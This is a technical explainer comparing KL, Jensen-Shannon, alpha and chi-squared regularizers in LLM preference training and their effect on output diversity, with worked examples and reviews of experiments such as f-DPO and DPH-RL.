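| Regularizer | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 46.5% | 20.0% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |
| Forward KL | 46.6% | 24.4% | 3.5% | 0.36% |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 46.5% | 22.4% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
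| Jensen-Shannon | 43.1% | 9.6% | 0.00003% | practically 0 |
| Chi-squared | 48.3% | 32.7% | exactly 0 | exactly 0 |

Chi-squared preserves more of B than the other divergences at β = 1 and less at β = 0.1. Reverse KL reproduces the 80–20 split exactly at β = 1.

At β = 10 the policy stays close to the reference model, where the penalties differ only in scale. That scale is the curvature f″(1), which determines how quickly the penalty starts to rise. It is half as large for Jensen-Shannon as for the KL divergences. The generators also differ in f′(1), but *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026) shows that adding any multiple of u − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged, so f′(1) can be set to zero.

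One correction is to choose β so that every penalty has the same curvature at the reference model. For Jensen-Shannon this means doubling β to 0.2, which raises B's share from 0.00003% to 0.03%. That is more than 300 times B's share under reverse KL at β = 0.1, whereas at equal β Jensen-Shannon preserves less of the unpopular answer than reverse KL does. After the correction, Jensen-Shannon falls between forward and reverse KL, as its reputation suggests.

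The definition matters just as much, because two teams could report the same divergence and the same β but train towards very different policies. The textbook Jensen-Shannon divergence, for example, is half of Wang and colleagues' version, and at β = 0.1 it makes B's share about a million times smaller than theirs does.

Even with equal curvature, the penalties agree only near the reference model. At the values of β common in preference training, the optimum is often far from that model, and no single rescaling makes the five curves coincide there.

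### Policies that earn the same reward

A developer usually wants to know which penalty gives the most diversity for a given quality, and the fair way to test this is to compare policies with the same average reward. In the two-answer example, such policies are identical whatever penalty produced them, because average reward depends only on how often the policy answers A. All the differences at β = 0.1 arose because the divergences led to different rates of answering A, and therefore different average rewards.

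With three or more answers, policies can earn the same reward in different ways. If the reference model is uniform over n answers, then

KL(policy || reference) = log n − entropy of the policy.

With a uniform reference, penalising reverse KL is the same as rewarding entropy. No policy with the same average reward as the reverse KL optimum can have higher entropy, because such a policy would score better on the objective than the optimum. The supposedly mode-seeking penalty therefore gives the most diverse policy available at each level of reward.

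Take three equally likely answers with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and choose β separately for each regularizer so that the average reward is 0.9:

| Regularizer | β required | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.29 | 82.6% | 14.7% | 2.6% | 0.536 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.51 | 83.8% | 12.4% | 3.8% | 0.531 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 0.23 | 84.3% | 11.4% | 4.3% | 0.527 |
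| Forward KL | 0.16 | 85.1% | 9.7% | 5.1% | 0.516 |
| Chi-squared | 0.14 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 0.500 |

Forward KL gives the worst answer about twice as much probability as reverse KL does. To earn the same reward, it must also give more to the best answer, which leaves the middle answer with a third less. Whether this counts as better coverage depends on whether the worst answer is an unpopular opinion or nonsense. At β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is 5 below the best keeps at least about 2% of its reference probability under forward KL, while reverse KL multiplies its odds relative to the best answer by e^(−50).

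The differences in entropy are small. The two KLs give entropies 0.02 apart, whereas changing β can move entropy anywhere from zero to 1.10, the maximum for three answers. The required values of β differ by a factor of nearly four, so a comparison at equal β would mostly have measured differences in regularization strength.

Language models are never uniform over answers, and this weakens the guarantee. In general, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also sets out,

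−KL(policy || reference) = entropy of the policy + average of log π_ref(y) over the policy's answers.

The second term favors answers that are likely under the reference model. Among policies with the same expected reward, the reverse KL optimum has the lowest reverse KL to the reference model, but not necessarily the highest entropy.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a bland answer 80% of the time, an excellent answer 10% of the time and a bad answer 10% of the time. The rewards are again 0.5, 1 and 0, and both tuned policies again have an average reward of 0.9. Reverse KL now gives 19.8% to the bland answer, 80.1% to the excellent one and 0.1% to the bad one. Forward KL gives them 17.8%, 81.1% and 1.1%. Forward KL has the higher entropy this time, 0.527 against 0.504, and the higher entropy again comes with more probability on the bad answer.

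So when rewards are equal, which direction of KL gives the more diverse policy depends on the reference model. An experiment can show which one does for a particular model and dataset, but only if it varies β and compares policies with similar rewards.

### Ratios between answers

Reverse KL has a further property that makes its target easy to read. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z, and GX-Chen and colleagues build their analysis on the result:

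log( π*(A)/π*(B) ) = log( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

Under reverse KL, the odds between two answers depend only on those two answers. Under the other four regularizers, they also depend on the normalizing constant λ, and therefore on the rewards of every other answer the model might write.

Dividing by β turns small reward gaps into large differences in probability. If the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability, the policy's odds of choosing A over B are the odds that people prefer A, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, a 55–45 preference becomes an 88–12 split in the policy's answers, and 60–40 becomes 98–2. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example from reinforcement learning, where they describe β = 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer e¹⁰⁰ (roughly 3 × 10⁴³) times more likely, so in practice the policy gives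 only that answer, even if the other is nearly as good.

If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the policy keeps the reference model's odds at every β. An answer that was 15 times rarer than an equally good alternative stays 15 times rarer, even with a weaker penalty, because the reward doesn't favor it. GX-Chen and colleagues note that the same holds for forward KL. The general formula shows that it holds for all five regularizers, because equal rewards imply equal values of u for any answers the policy gives. If the reference model gives one of several equally good answers much more probability than the others, changing the divergence won't even out the probabilities.

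A learned reward model is unlikely to produce exact ties, however, and the familiarity bias that Zhang and colleagues estimated would break them in favor of the likelier answer. In the earlier 60–40 example, switching from reverse to forward KL makes no visible difference when the bias weight w equals β. When w is five times β, forward KL gives an 85–15 split instead of the 92–8 split under reverse KL.

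When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer the policy prefers. Setting the two target probabilities equal gives the crossover point:

β = (r(B) − r(A)) / ( log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B) ).

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible tokens and two peaks in the reward. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05. The other had a higher reward, 1.0, but a lower log reference probability, −5.95. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the policy favored the peak that was likelier under the reference at β = 0.15 and the more rewarding one at β = 0.10. Both peaks had substantial probability only near the crossover.

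At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.23 makes up for an answer being ten times rarer than another. Developers who lower β to get better answers therefore also change which answer dominates.

### Rare answers with high rewards

The crossover formula holds only for reverse KL. For the other penalties, the fate of a rare answer with a high reward depends on how f′ behaves when u is large. Suppose the reference model gives one answer with a probability of one in a million. That answer has a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The target probabilities for the rare answer are:

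| Regularizer | Share of the rare answer |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.0006% |
| Reverse KL | 2.2% |
| Forward KL | 90% |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 96% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 99.995% |

Under the last three divergences, the marginal penalty for adding probability to an answer has a maximum. f′ never rises more than 1 above its starting value under forward KL, 2 under this alpha divergence and 0.69 under Jensen-Shannon. At β = 0.1, this limits the marginal penalty to 0.2 or less, well below the reward lead of 1, so the policy keeps adding probability until the marginal penalty on the other answers has fallen far enough. Under reverse KL the marginal penalty has no maximum, and under chi-squared it rises in proportion to u.

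GX-Chen and colleagues describe the limiting case for forward KL, in which the reference model never gives a particular answer. Such an answer adds nothing to the penalty, so if it has a higher reward than any answer the reference model does give, the best policy may give it most of the probability.

A penalty that lets a rare answer take over is useful if the reward is right, but dangerous if the reward model has made a mistake. That danger is the main argument for chi-squared. The example also shows that "mass-covering" can misdescribe the target policy's diversity. Under forward KL, the one-in-a-million answer takes 90% of the probability, leaving 10% for everything the reference model normally writes.

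### When the reward gap is large relative to β

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the average-reward term in the objective. It argues that a KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. The formulas above support this. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten, so the size of a reward gap matters only relative to β.

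Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that neither KL nor Jensen-Shannon can hold out against a large enough gap. They study reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and their theorem concerns strategies, which are groups of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together. Choose any small ε. If the best strategy's lead over the second best is at least some finite multiple of β, the optimal policy gives the best strategy a probability of at least 1 − ε. With m for the best strategy's reference probability, the multiples in their proof are:

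- ln( (1 − m)(1 − ε)/(mε) ) for reverse KL
- (1 − m)/ε for forward KL
- ln 2/ε for Jensen-Shannon, in its textbook form.

With m = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, these come to 4.6, 50 and 69. The theorem guarantees only that these leads are large enough, and smaller ones may be too. The 69 for Jensen-Shannon is a very loose bound, because its proof uses only the fact that this divergence never exceeds ln 2. Solving the two-answer case exactly gives 1.8 for the textbook divergence and 3.5 for Wang and colleagues' version, so both are less resistant than reverse KL in that case.

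The next table gives exact figures for two answers with equal reference probabilities, calculated with Wang and colleagues' generators. The last column shows the lead as a preference rate at β = 0.1.

| Regularizer | Lead that gives the better answer 99% | Lead that gives it 99.9% | Preference rate that gives it 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.5β | 5.8β | 59% |
| Chi-squared | 3.9β | 4.0β | 60% |
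| Reverse KL | 4.6β | 6.9β | 61% |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 12.7β | 43β | 78% |
| Forward KL | 49.5β | 500β | 99.3% |

Under all five divergences, a large enough lead in reward for the better answer shrinks the worse answer's share, but at very different rates. Cutting that share by a factor of ten takes a lead about ten times as large under forward KL, but only another 2.3β under reverse KL. This favors forward KL when a developer has to use a small β and wants to keep answers that most people rank second. Some of this advantage disappears when policies are compared at equal reward, because forward KL also keeps more of the answers that nobody wants.

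The theorem transfers to preference training more easily than the rest of Huang and colleagues' theory. To treat each strategy as having a fixed reward, they assume that the mix of solutions within it stays constant over a limited number of training steps. In preference training, the reward model already assigns each answer a fixed score, so the calculation applies directly to the target distribution. A KL penalty can still be useful, since for any given set of rewards a large enough β will keep the second answer's probability from becoming negligible. But a larger β also lowers the expected reward, and a β that works for one prompt may be too small for another where the reward gap is wider.

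## Is reverse KL's mode-seeking the real cause?

A trained policy can lack diversity because its target distribution does, or because training ended at a policy less diverse than the target. The usual complaint about reverse KL is that it causes the second problem, because a model fitted with it concentrates on one peak of the target and gives too little probability to the others.

### Fitting one Gaussian to two peaks

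The argument comes from variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by searching a chosen family of simpler ones for the member with the smallest divergence from it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Christopher Bishop's textbook for the standard picture and Thomas Minka's work on alpha divergences for the general theory.

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves (Gaussians) centred at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the family contains only single Gaussians. Here are two candidates:

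| Fitted Gaussian | Reverse KL, KL(fit \|\| target) | Forward KL, KL(target \|\| fit) |
|---|---|---|
| On one peak: mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| Across both: mean 0, standard deviation 4.1 | 2.10 | 0.72 |

Reverse KL favors the first candidate. It averages over samples from the fitted Gaussian, nearly all of which land where the target has high probability, so missing half the target adds only ln 2 to the divergence. Forward KL favors the second, which covers both peaks but puts 37% of its probability between −2 and 2, where the target has about 2%. If the peaks represented two good answers, much of what lies between them might be nonsense.

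Both candidates are poor because no single Gaussian has two peaks. If the family included two-peaked mixtures, both divergences would have the same optimum, because each is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. GX-Chen and colleagues showed this in a simulation. When they fitted a single Gaussian, the two directions of KL behaved as textbooks describe, but both directions recovered both peaks when they gave every outcome its own adjustable probability. They consider large language models closer to the second case.

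### The penalty and the fit

To apply the argument to preference training, one has to know which divergence the training uses to approach its target. For the standard objective, the answer comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The target π* under a reverse KL penalty satisfies

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

Substituting this into the divergence between policy and target gives

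KL(π || π*) = KL(π || π_ref) − (average reward of π)/β + log Z,

and multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

average reward − β · KL(π || π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π || π*).

The left side is the training objective. Since Z does not depend on the policy, maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(policy || target). Standard RLHF therefore fits its target by reverse KL. The identity holds for every policy, so it still applies when the model cannot represent the target.

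Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the target as the posterior. RLHF then amounts to variational inference whose variational family is every distribution the network can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which reproduces the proof, notes that the result was already known in research on control as inference.

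This reading distinguishes two kinds of failure, choosing a target that misrepresents what people want and approximating a good target badly. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and that it offers little help with choosing settings such as β.

One might expect a forward KL penalty to make training fit its target by forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues proved that it does not. Under that penalty, adding probability to an answer y improves the objective at the rate

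r(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y).

If training were minimising KL(h || policy) for some target h, the rate would be h(y)/π(y). Constants that are equal for all answers make no difference, so the two agree only if

h(y) = β · π_ref(y) + (r(y) + c) · π(y)

for some constant c. Unless every answer has the same reward, this h contains the current policy and so changes with every update. No fixed target fits the description.

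The divergence that a forward KL penalty does minimise follows from the general formula for the optimum. With u for the policy's ratio to the reference model and u* for the target's ratio, a policy falls short of the best possible objective by

β · Σ π_ref(y) · [ f(u) − f(u*) − f′(u*) · (u − u*) ].

For reverse KL, the shortfall simplifies to β · KL(π || π*), as before. For forward KL, it becomes β · Σ π_ref(y) · (v − 1 − log v), where v = π(y)/π*(y). This grows without limit as v approaches zero, so a forward KL penalty does discourage giving almost no probability to answers in the target. But the shortfall weights each answer by its probability under the reference model, whereas a true forward KL fit would weight it by its probability under the target.

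GX-Chen and colleagues note in a later abstract that the regularizer determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. If someone swaps the regularizer and diversity rises, either change could be responsible. Testing the mode-seeking account requires an experiment that changes the divergence being minimised while keeping the target fixed.

### An experiment with a fixed target

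Go and colleagues developed f-DPG, which trains a language model π to approximate a target distribution p specified by the developer. The model generates texts, and each text receives a pseudo-reward of −f′(π/p), where f defines the chosen divergence between π and p. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates using these pseudo-rewards reduce that divergence. They compared forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and total variation. With reverse KL and the standard target, f-DPG is equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty.

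Most of their experiments used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one, the target distribution favored texts that a sentiment classifier rated highly, with β = 0.1. In others, every text had to contain a particular word, such as "amazing", which appeared in about one in a thousand GPT-2 texts before tuning, or "Wikileaks", which appeared in eight per million. In a third set, the goal applied to the distribution as a whole, such as having half of all generated biographies use more female than male pronouns. They also tested summarization and code.

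The sentiment task gave the clearest support for the mode-seeking account. Perplexity in this table measures how unlikely the texts are under a separate language model, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing.

| Fitting divergence | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 |
| Total variation | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 |
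| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 |

Reverse KL produced the highest sentiment scores and the least varied text. It came closest to the target as measured by reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences. The entropy gap is no larger than the reported spread of 8 to 10, but the self-BLEU gap is several times its spread of 0.01.

Some of the extra diversity under the other divergences came from text to which the target gives almost no probability. The target multiplies GPT-2's probability for each text by the tenth power of its classifier score, so a text that scores 0.06 gets less than a trillionth of the weight it would get with a perfect score. Go and colleagues printed six sample texts for each method. All six from reverse KL scored 1.00, while three of the six from Jensen-Shannon scored 0.06 or less. Six samples are very few, but the average scores differ in the same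 direction.

On the tasks that required a particular word, reverse KL tended to give lower entropy, but there was no significant difference in the diversity of the generated sentences. Forward KL was the worst at including the required word, which appeared in 45% of its texts, compared with 60–66% for the other three methods. Even when measured by forward KL, it ended further from the target than the methods that minimised other divergences.

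Go and colleagues attribute forward KL's lag to noise. Its pseudo-reward depends on p/π, which is very large for a text that is likely under the target but that the policy rarely generates, so progress depends on a few rare samples. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the team chose the training settings to suit forward KL and used them for all four methods. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still lagged.

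Across the tasks, reverse KL generally gave high alignment with the goal and low diversity, and forward KL gave the opposite. Jensen-Shannon always gave one of the best trade-offs between the two. On the sentiment task, the ordering stayed the same as model size increased to 1.5 billion parameters. However, the forward KL models may be diverse partly because they learned slowly and so stayed close to their diverse starting point.

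The model may not have been able to represent any of these targets exactly. Go and colleagues tested a target that it could certainly represent. They started with a GPT-2 model that had been further trained on film reviews and used the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture, as the target. Forward KL again made slow progress. Under reverse KL, the policy's entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered as the policy converged to the target, so mode-seeking was a temporary stage of training when the model could represent the target.

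### Evidence from a larger model

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) make the best experimental case for the mode-seeking account in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They used about 10,000 problems for training and 200 more for testing. Their target was the reference model with its incorrect proofs removed and its correct ones kept in the same relative proportions.

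They kept this target fixed and trained models to match it using alpha divergences. Their α scale is reversed from the earlier tables, with forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. Models trained at α = 0.25 solved more test problems in 256 attempts than those trained with any other method in the study. Models trained at α = 0.995 and above did about as well on the first attempt as those trained by standard reinforcement learning, but solved fewer problems overall than the α = 0.25 models. The model trained with GRPO and no KL penalty solved many more problems than the reference model on the first attempt, but fewer by the sixteenth. For one problem, the GRPO model wrote 16 identical proofs.

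Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the target is sound and that the diversity loss comes from the divergence used to fit it "within a restricted parametric family". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis of GRPO and related methods. The target can't be sampled directly, so the paper approximates forward KL within each group of answers the policy generates.

The Lean results show that the fitting method can matter a great deal for a modern model, but they are weaker evidence that reverse KL itself is the cause. GRPO without a penalty has no unique target, since a policy that always writes the same correct proof earns as much reward as one that writes many different ones. Reverse KL also cannot be used with the filtered target, because it is infinite for any policy that sometimes writes a wrong proof. As α approaches 1, the pseudo-reward becomes the plain correctness score,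 which does not reward the policy for spreading its probability over different correct proofs.

GRPO with a strong reverse KL penalty (β = 0.1) also preserved most of the reference model's ability to solve hard problems, though it solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the α = 0.25 model.

### When the model cannot represent its target

Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* why a language model might resemble the single Gaussian after all. A model can concentrate on one correct answer by learning a single sequence of tokens, but to reproduce all the correct answers in their original proportions, it has to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the answers diverge. Researchers have proved that, for some simple tests of correctness, no standard language model can do this exactly.

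Dymetman's example is small enough to calculate exactly. Each answer is three tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of three, and is correct if its first and last tokens match. The reference model is right about 35% of the time. The policy chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot in general make the third match the first. It can guarantee a correct answer only by restricting which answers it produces.

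At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three answers that consist of one repeated token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of those three, although the target still included the other eight correct answers. This matches the textbook description of mode-seeking, and lowering β makes it worse.

The policy with the lowest forward KL stayed much closer to the target's spread of answers, but it was correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model. When a model cannot represent its target, the choice of divergence determines which part of the target it fails to match.

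No one knows how far large models fall short of their targets in this way. They are far more flexible than Dymetman's policy, but the impossibility proofs also apply to them. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether their results reflect such a limit or the path that training took.

### Stopping before the optimum

The optimization path matters even when the model can represent the target. Dymetman repeated the calculation with a policy that could see both earlier tokens, and it still collapsed at small β. The early updates pushed so strongly towards correct answers that the policy concentrated on very few of them before it approached the target. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The calculation used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not contribute to the collapse.

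A simple case shows why recovery can be slow. Suppose the target gives an answer 10% of the time, but the policy has let it become rarer. The table shows how strongly each divergence pushes the answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, back up:

| Policy's current share | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.024 | 0.09 |
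| 0.1% | 0.0047 | 0.099 |
| 0.0001% | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

Under forward KL, the push on an answer equals the target's share minus the policy's share, so it is strongest when the answer has almost vanished. Under reverse KL, the push is proportional to the policy's share multiplied by a logarithm. As the answer vanishes, the share shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows, so the push weakens. Both have the same optimum, but a policy fitted by reverse KL may take a very long time to restore an answer it has nearly lost.

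These are average pushes, but training relies on samples. If the policy gives an answer 1% of the time, a batch of 16 samples has an 85% chance of missing it. Forward KL's advantage is therefore hard to realise when the samples come from the policy. Its strong average push is made up of rare, very large updates, and this noise held back forward KL in f-DPG.

Many RLHF runs also stop well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the equivalence with Bayesian inference holds only as training converges. It also reports that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model. At a given distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true reward.

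Stopping early usually keeps a policy closer to its diverse starting point. But if entropy falls and then recovers, as it did in Go and colleagues' film-review experiment, stopping at the low point leaves the model less diverse than at the start. This temporary loss of diversity is the part of the mode-seeking account most likely to hold for large models, because it can happen even when the model can represent the target.

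### Which losses can mode-seeking explain?

The mode-seeking explanation is most convincing for tasks with checkable answers. Equally rewarded answers have the same odds relative to each other in the target distribution as in the reference model, so if training changes those odds, the target is not the cause.

GX-Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one of their runs collapsed onto a single answer, even though the objective's target distribution included both. That answer was usually 1, which was already more likely before training.

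In preference training, answers have different rewards, so the target is often already concentrated. In the earlier example of an answer that 20% of people prefer, the target at β = 0.1 includes it about once in a million samples, and a perfect fit using forward KL would produce the same share. Mode-seeking can do more damage when several answers have nearly equal rewards, as with jokes or stories, because the target may still have several peaks and the model could miss some of them.

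DPO trains on fixed preference pairs, without sampling from the policy, and its loss is not a reverse KL divergence from the target. The mode-seeking argument therefore does not explain the 23 points of diversity that Olmo's Instruct model lost during DPO. The argument also does not apply to Wang and colleagues' versions of DPO with other divergences, which change the target and the size of each update but fit the preference data with the same logistic loss.

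## Do other divergences keep outputs more diverse in experiments?

Wang and colleagues developed f-DPO, a generalised version of DPO that changes the regularizer but keeps the preference pairs and the logistic loss, which allows a direct test of other divergences on preference data. In their experiments, forward KL produced more varied text than reverse KL but fitted the preferences much less well. Forward KL has done better in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, although the main experiment there changed other things besides the divergence.

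### How f-DPO removes the normalizing constant

Ordinary DPO does not need to estimate the normalizing constant Z, because log Z cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from another. The same derivation with another divergence gives a reward of β · f′(Z · u), where u is again the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. Under forward KL, the reward is −β/(Z · u), and subtracting two of these rewards does not remove Z. Estimating Z would take many samples for every prompt, and avoiding that sampling is DPO's main attraction.

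Wang and colleagues got around this by writing out both constraints on the policy. Its probabilities must add up to 1, which introduces the multiplier λ used earlier. They must also not be negative, which introduces a second multiplier, a(y) ≥ 0, for each answer. At the optimum,

r(y) = β · f′(u) + λ − a(y).

Since λ is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels. The other multiplier varies between answers, but an optimality condition called complementary slackness requires a(y) · π(y) = 0. If the best policy gives every answer some probability, a(y) is therefore zero everywhere, and what remains is the f-DPO loss:

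loss = −log σ( β · f′(u_w) − β · f′(u_l) ),

with u_w and u_l for the ratios of the winning and losing answers.

The condition holds for forward and reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and the alpha divergences between 0 and 1, but not for chi-squared or total variation. Total variation's f′ also has no inverse, because it takes only two values, −½ and ½. Switching between the divergences that meet the condition means changing a single function in the training code.

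### Results on preference data

In a first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using β = 0.1 for every divergence. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with Jensen-Shannon and the alpha divergences in between.

Their main experiment used Anthropic's HH dataset, which records people's choices between pairs of assistant replies, judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and sampled 25 answers to each test prompt at a temperature of 1. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Higher values flatten the distribution over tokens.)

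| Regularizer | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha, α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Alpha, α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Accuracy in DPO normally means the share of held-out pairs in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the answer people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. Every f′ rises with u, so for all six models a pair counts as correct if training multiplied the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor than the other answer's.

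At a temperature of 1, forward KL scores better than reverse KL on all three diversity measures. It also scores better on self-BLEU and distinct-2 at 0.6 and 1.4, temperatures for which the paper gives no entropy figures. Jensen-Shannon is hard to tell apart from reverse KL, with slightly better self-BLEU at a temperature of 1 and slightly worse at the other two.

### More diversity or a weaker fit?

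The accuracy figures are less precise than their two decimals imply. All six match a whole number of correct answers out of 256 (172 for reverse KL, 171 for Jensen-Shannon, 139 for forward KL), so the test very likely used 256 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon differ by one correct answer, and the odd ordering of the alpha models could easily be chance. The 13-point gap between reverse and forward KL is too large to dismiss as chance. But forward KL's 54.3% is only about 1.4 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so this model may have learned very little from the preferences.

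A policy that has learned little stays close to the reference model, which is usually more diverse than a preference-tuned one. Wang and colleagues did not report the reference model's diversity, so we cannot tell from their figures whether forward KL preserved diversity as the policy learned or simply slowed learning.

The form of the loss may explain the slow learning. Under reverse KL, raising an answer's log-probability by a given amount always adds the same amount to its implied reward. Under forward KL, the addition is divided by u, the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. If a policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more likely, u is about 130, and the gradient that raises the answer's log-probability further is about 130 times smaller than under reverse KL at the same β and the same predicted preference. If both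 answers in a pair have ratios above 1, forward KL at β = 0.1 cannot predict more than a 52.5% preference for the winner, even if the policy has raised the winner's probability far more than the loser's. The loss can then fall substantially only if the losing answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

By rough interpolation, the reverse KL model would match forward KL's diversity at a sampling temperature of about 1.1 as measured by distinct-2, or 1.2 as measured by self-BLEU. At a temperature of 1.4, its distinct-2 score rises from 0.151 to 0.657 and its self-BLEU falls from 0.880 to 0.798. Raising the temperature requires no retraining and leaves the ranking accuracy at 67%, though it can make the text worse.

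Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. GPT-4 preferred Jensen-Shannon to reverse KL and to the alpha divergence, and slightly preferred the alpha divergence to forward KL. Jensen-Shannon's win doesn't conflict with its lower accuracy on HH, since that difference was a single pair. The win is a reason to try Jensen-Shannon for quality, but it is little evidence about diversity, where Jensen-Shannon and reverse KL were nearly equal. The models were weak by current standards. In one example from the paper, the Jensen-Shannon model repeats the same sentence about ribosomes several times and still beats a PPO model's answer.

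Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) later ran a better-designed comparison in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They trained f-DPO models on the same HH data, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The seven alpha values ranged from 0 (reverse KL) to 1 (forward KL), all at β = 0.1. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted diversity against quality, measuring diversity with both embeddings and a language model judge. Unlike a single accuracy figure, such plots can show whether one model is more varied than another at the same quality.

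Raising α above 1, which favors coverage more strongly, made the models produce incoherent text. Slocum and colleagues used these models as a baseline for their own method, which weights entropy separately. They kept β fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether reverse KL with a larger β would reach the same combinations of quality and diversity as the other α values. They also cite a 37% disagreement rate among raters in the HH data, so even an excellent model would fall well short of 100% accuracy, and 67% is a better fit than it may look.

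### Forward KL on tasks with checkable answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report larger gains for forward KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained models to solve mathematics problems and write SQL queries, where a program can check each answer. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the initial model attempt every prompt eight times. Prompts that it nearly always solves go into one set, and most of the others go into an exploration set. The threshold was six correct attempts for Llama models and seven for Qwen models.

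On the exploration set, the model trains on reward alone. On the prompts it had already mastered, it trains only on the divergence, calculated from correct answers that the initial model wrote before training. With forward KL, this is supervised learning on the model's own earlier successes, which Li and colleagues describe as rehearsal. Because the answers are written in advance, the reference model does not have to run during training.

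They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BIRD, a set of SQL problems, and tested it on BIRD and a second SQL benchmark, Spider. In the table, "one answer" is the model's accuracy when it picks the most likely token at each step, and "any of 16" is the share of problems it solves at least once in 16 samples. The weight corresponds to β.

| Penalty | Weight | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, any of 16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, any of 16 |
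|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| None (DAPO) | – | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| Reverse KL | 0.01 | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.01 | 59.8% | 68.1% | 76.4% | 80.8% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.2 | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. Li and colleagues trained each SQL method three times and chose the run with the highest 16-sample score on BIRD, so differences of a point or less mean little.

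On BIRD itself, forward and reverse KL are practically equal, and both keep more of the initial model's range than training without a penalty. This does not support the paper's claim that reverse KL "actively accelerates" the loss of range. On Spider, forward KL leads by 5 points with 16 samples and by 6 with one. The lead with one sample suggests that the forward KL model kept skills that the reverse KL model lost, as well as a wider variety of solutions.

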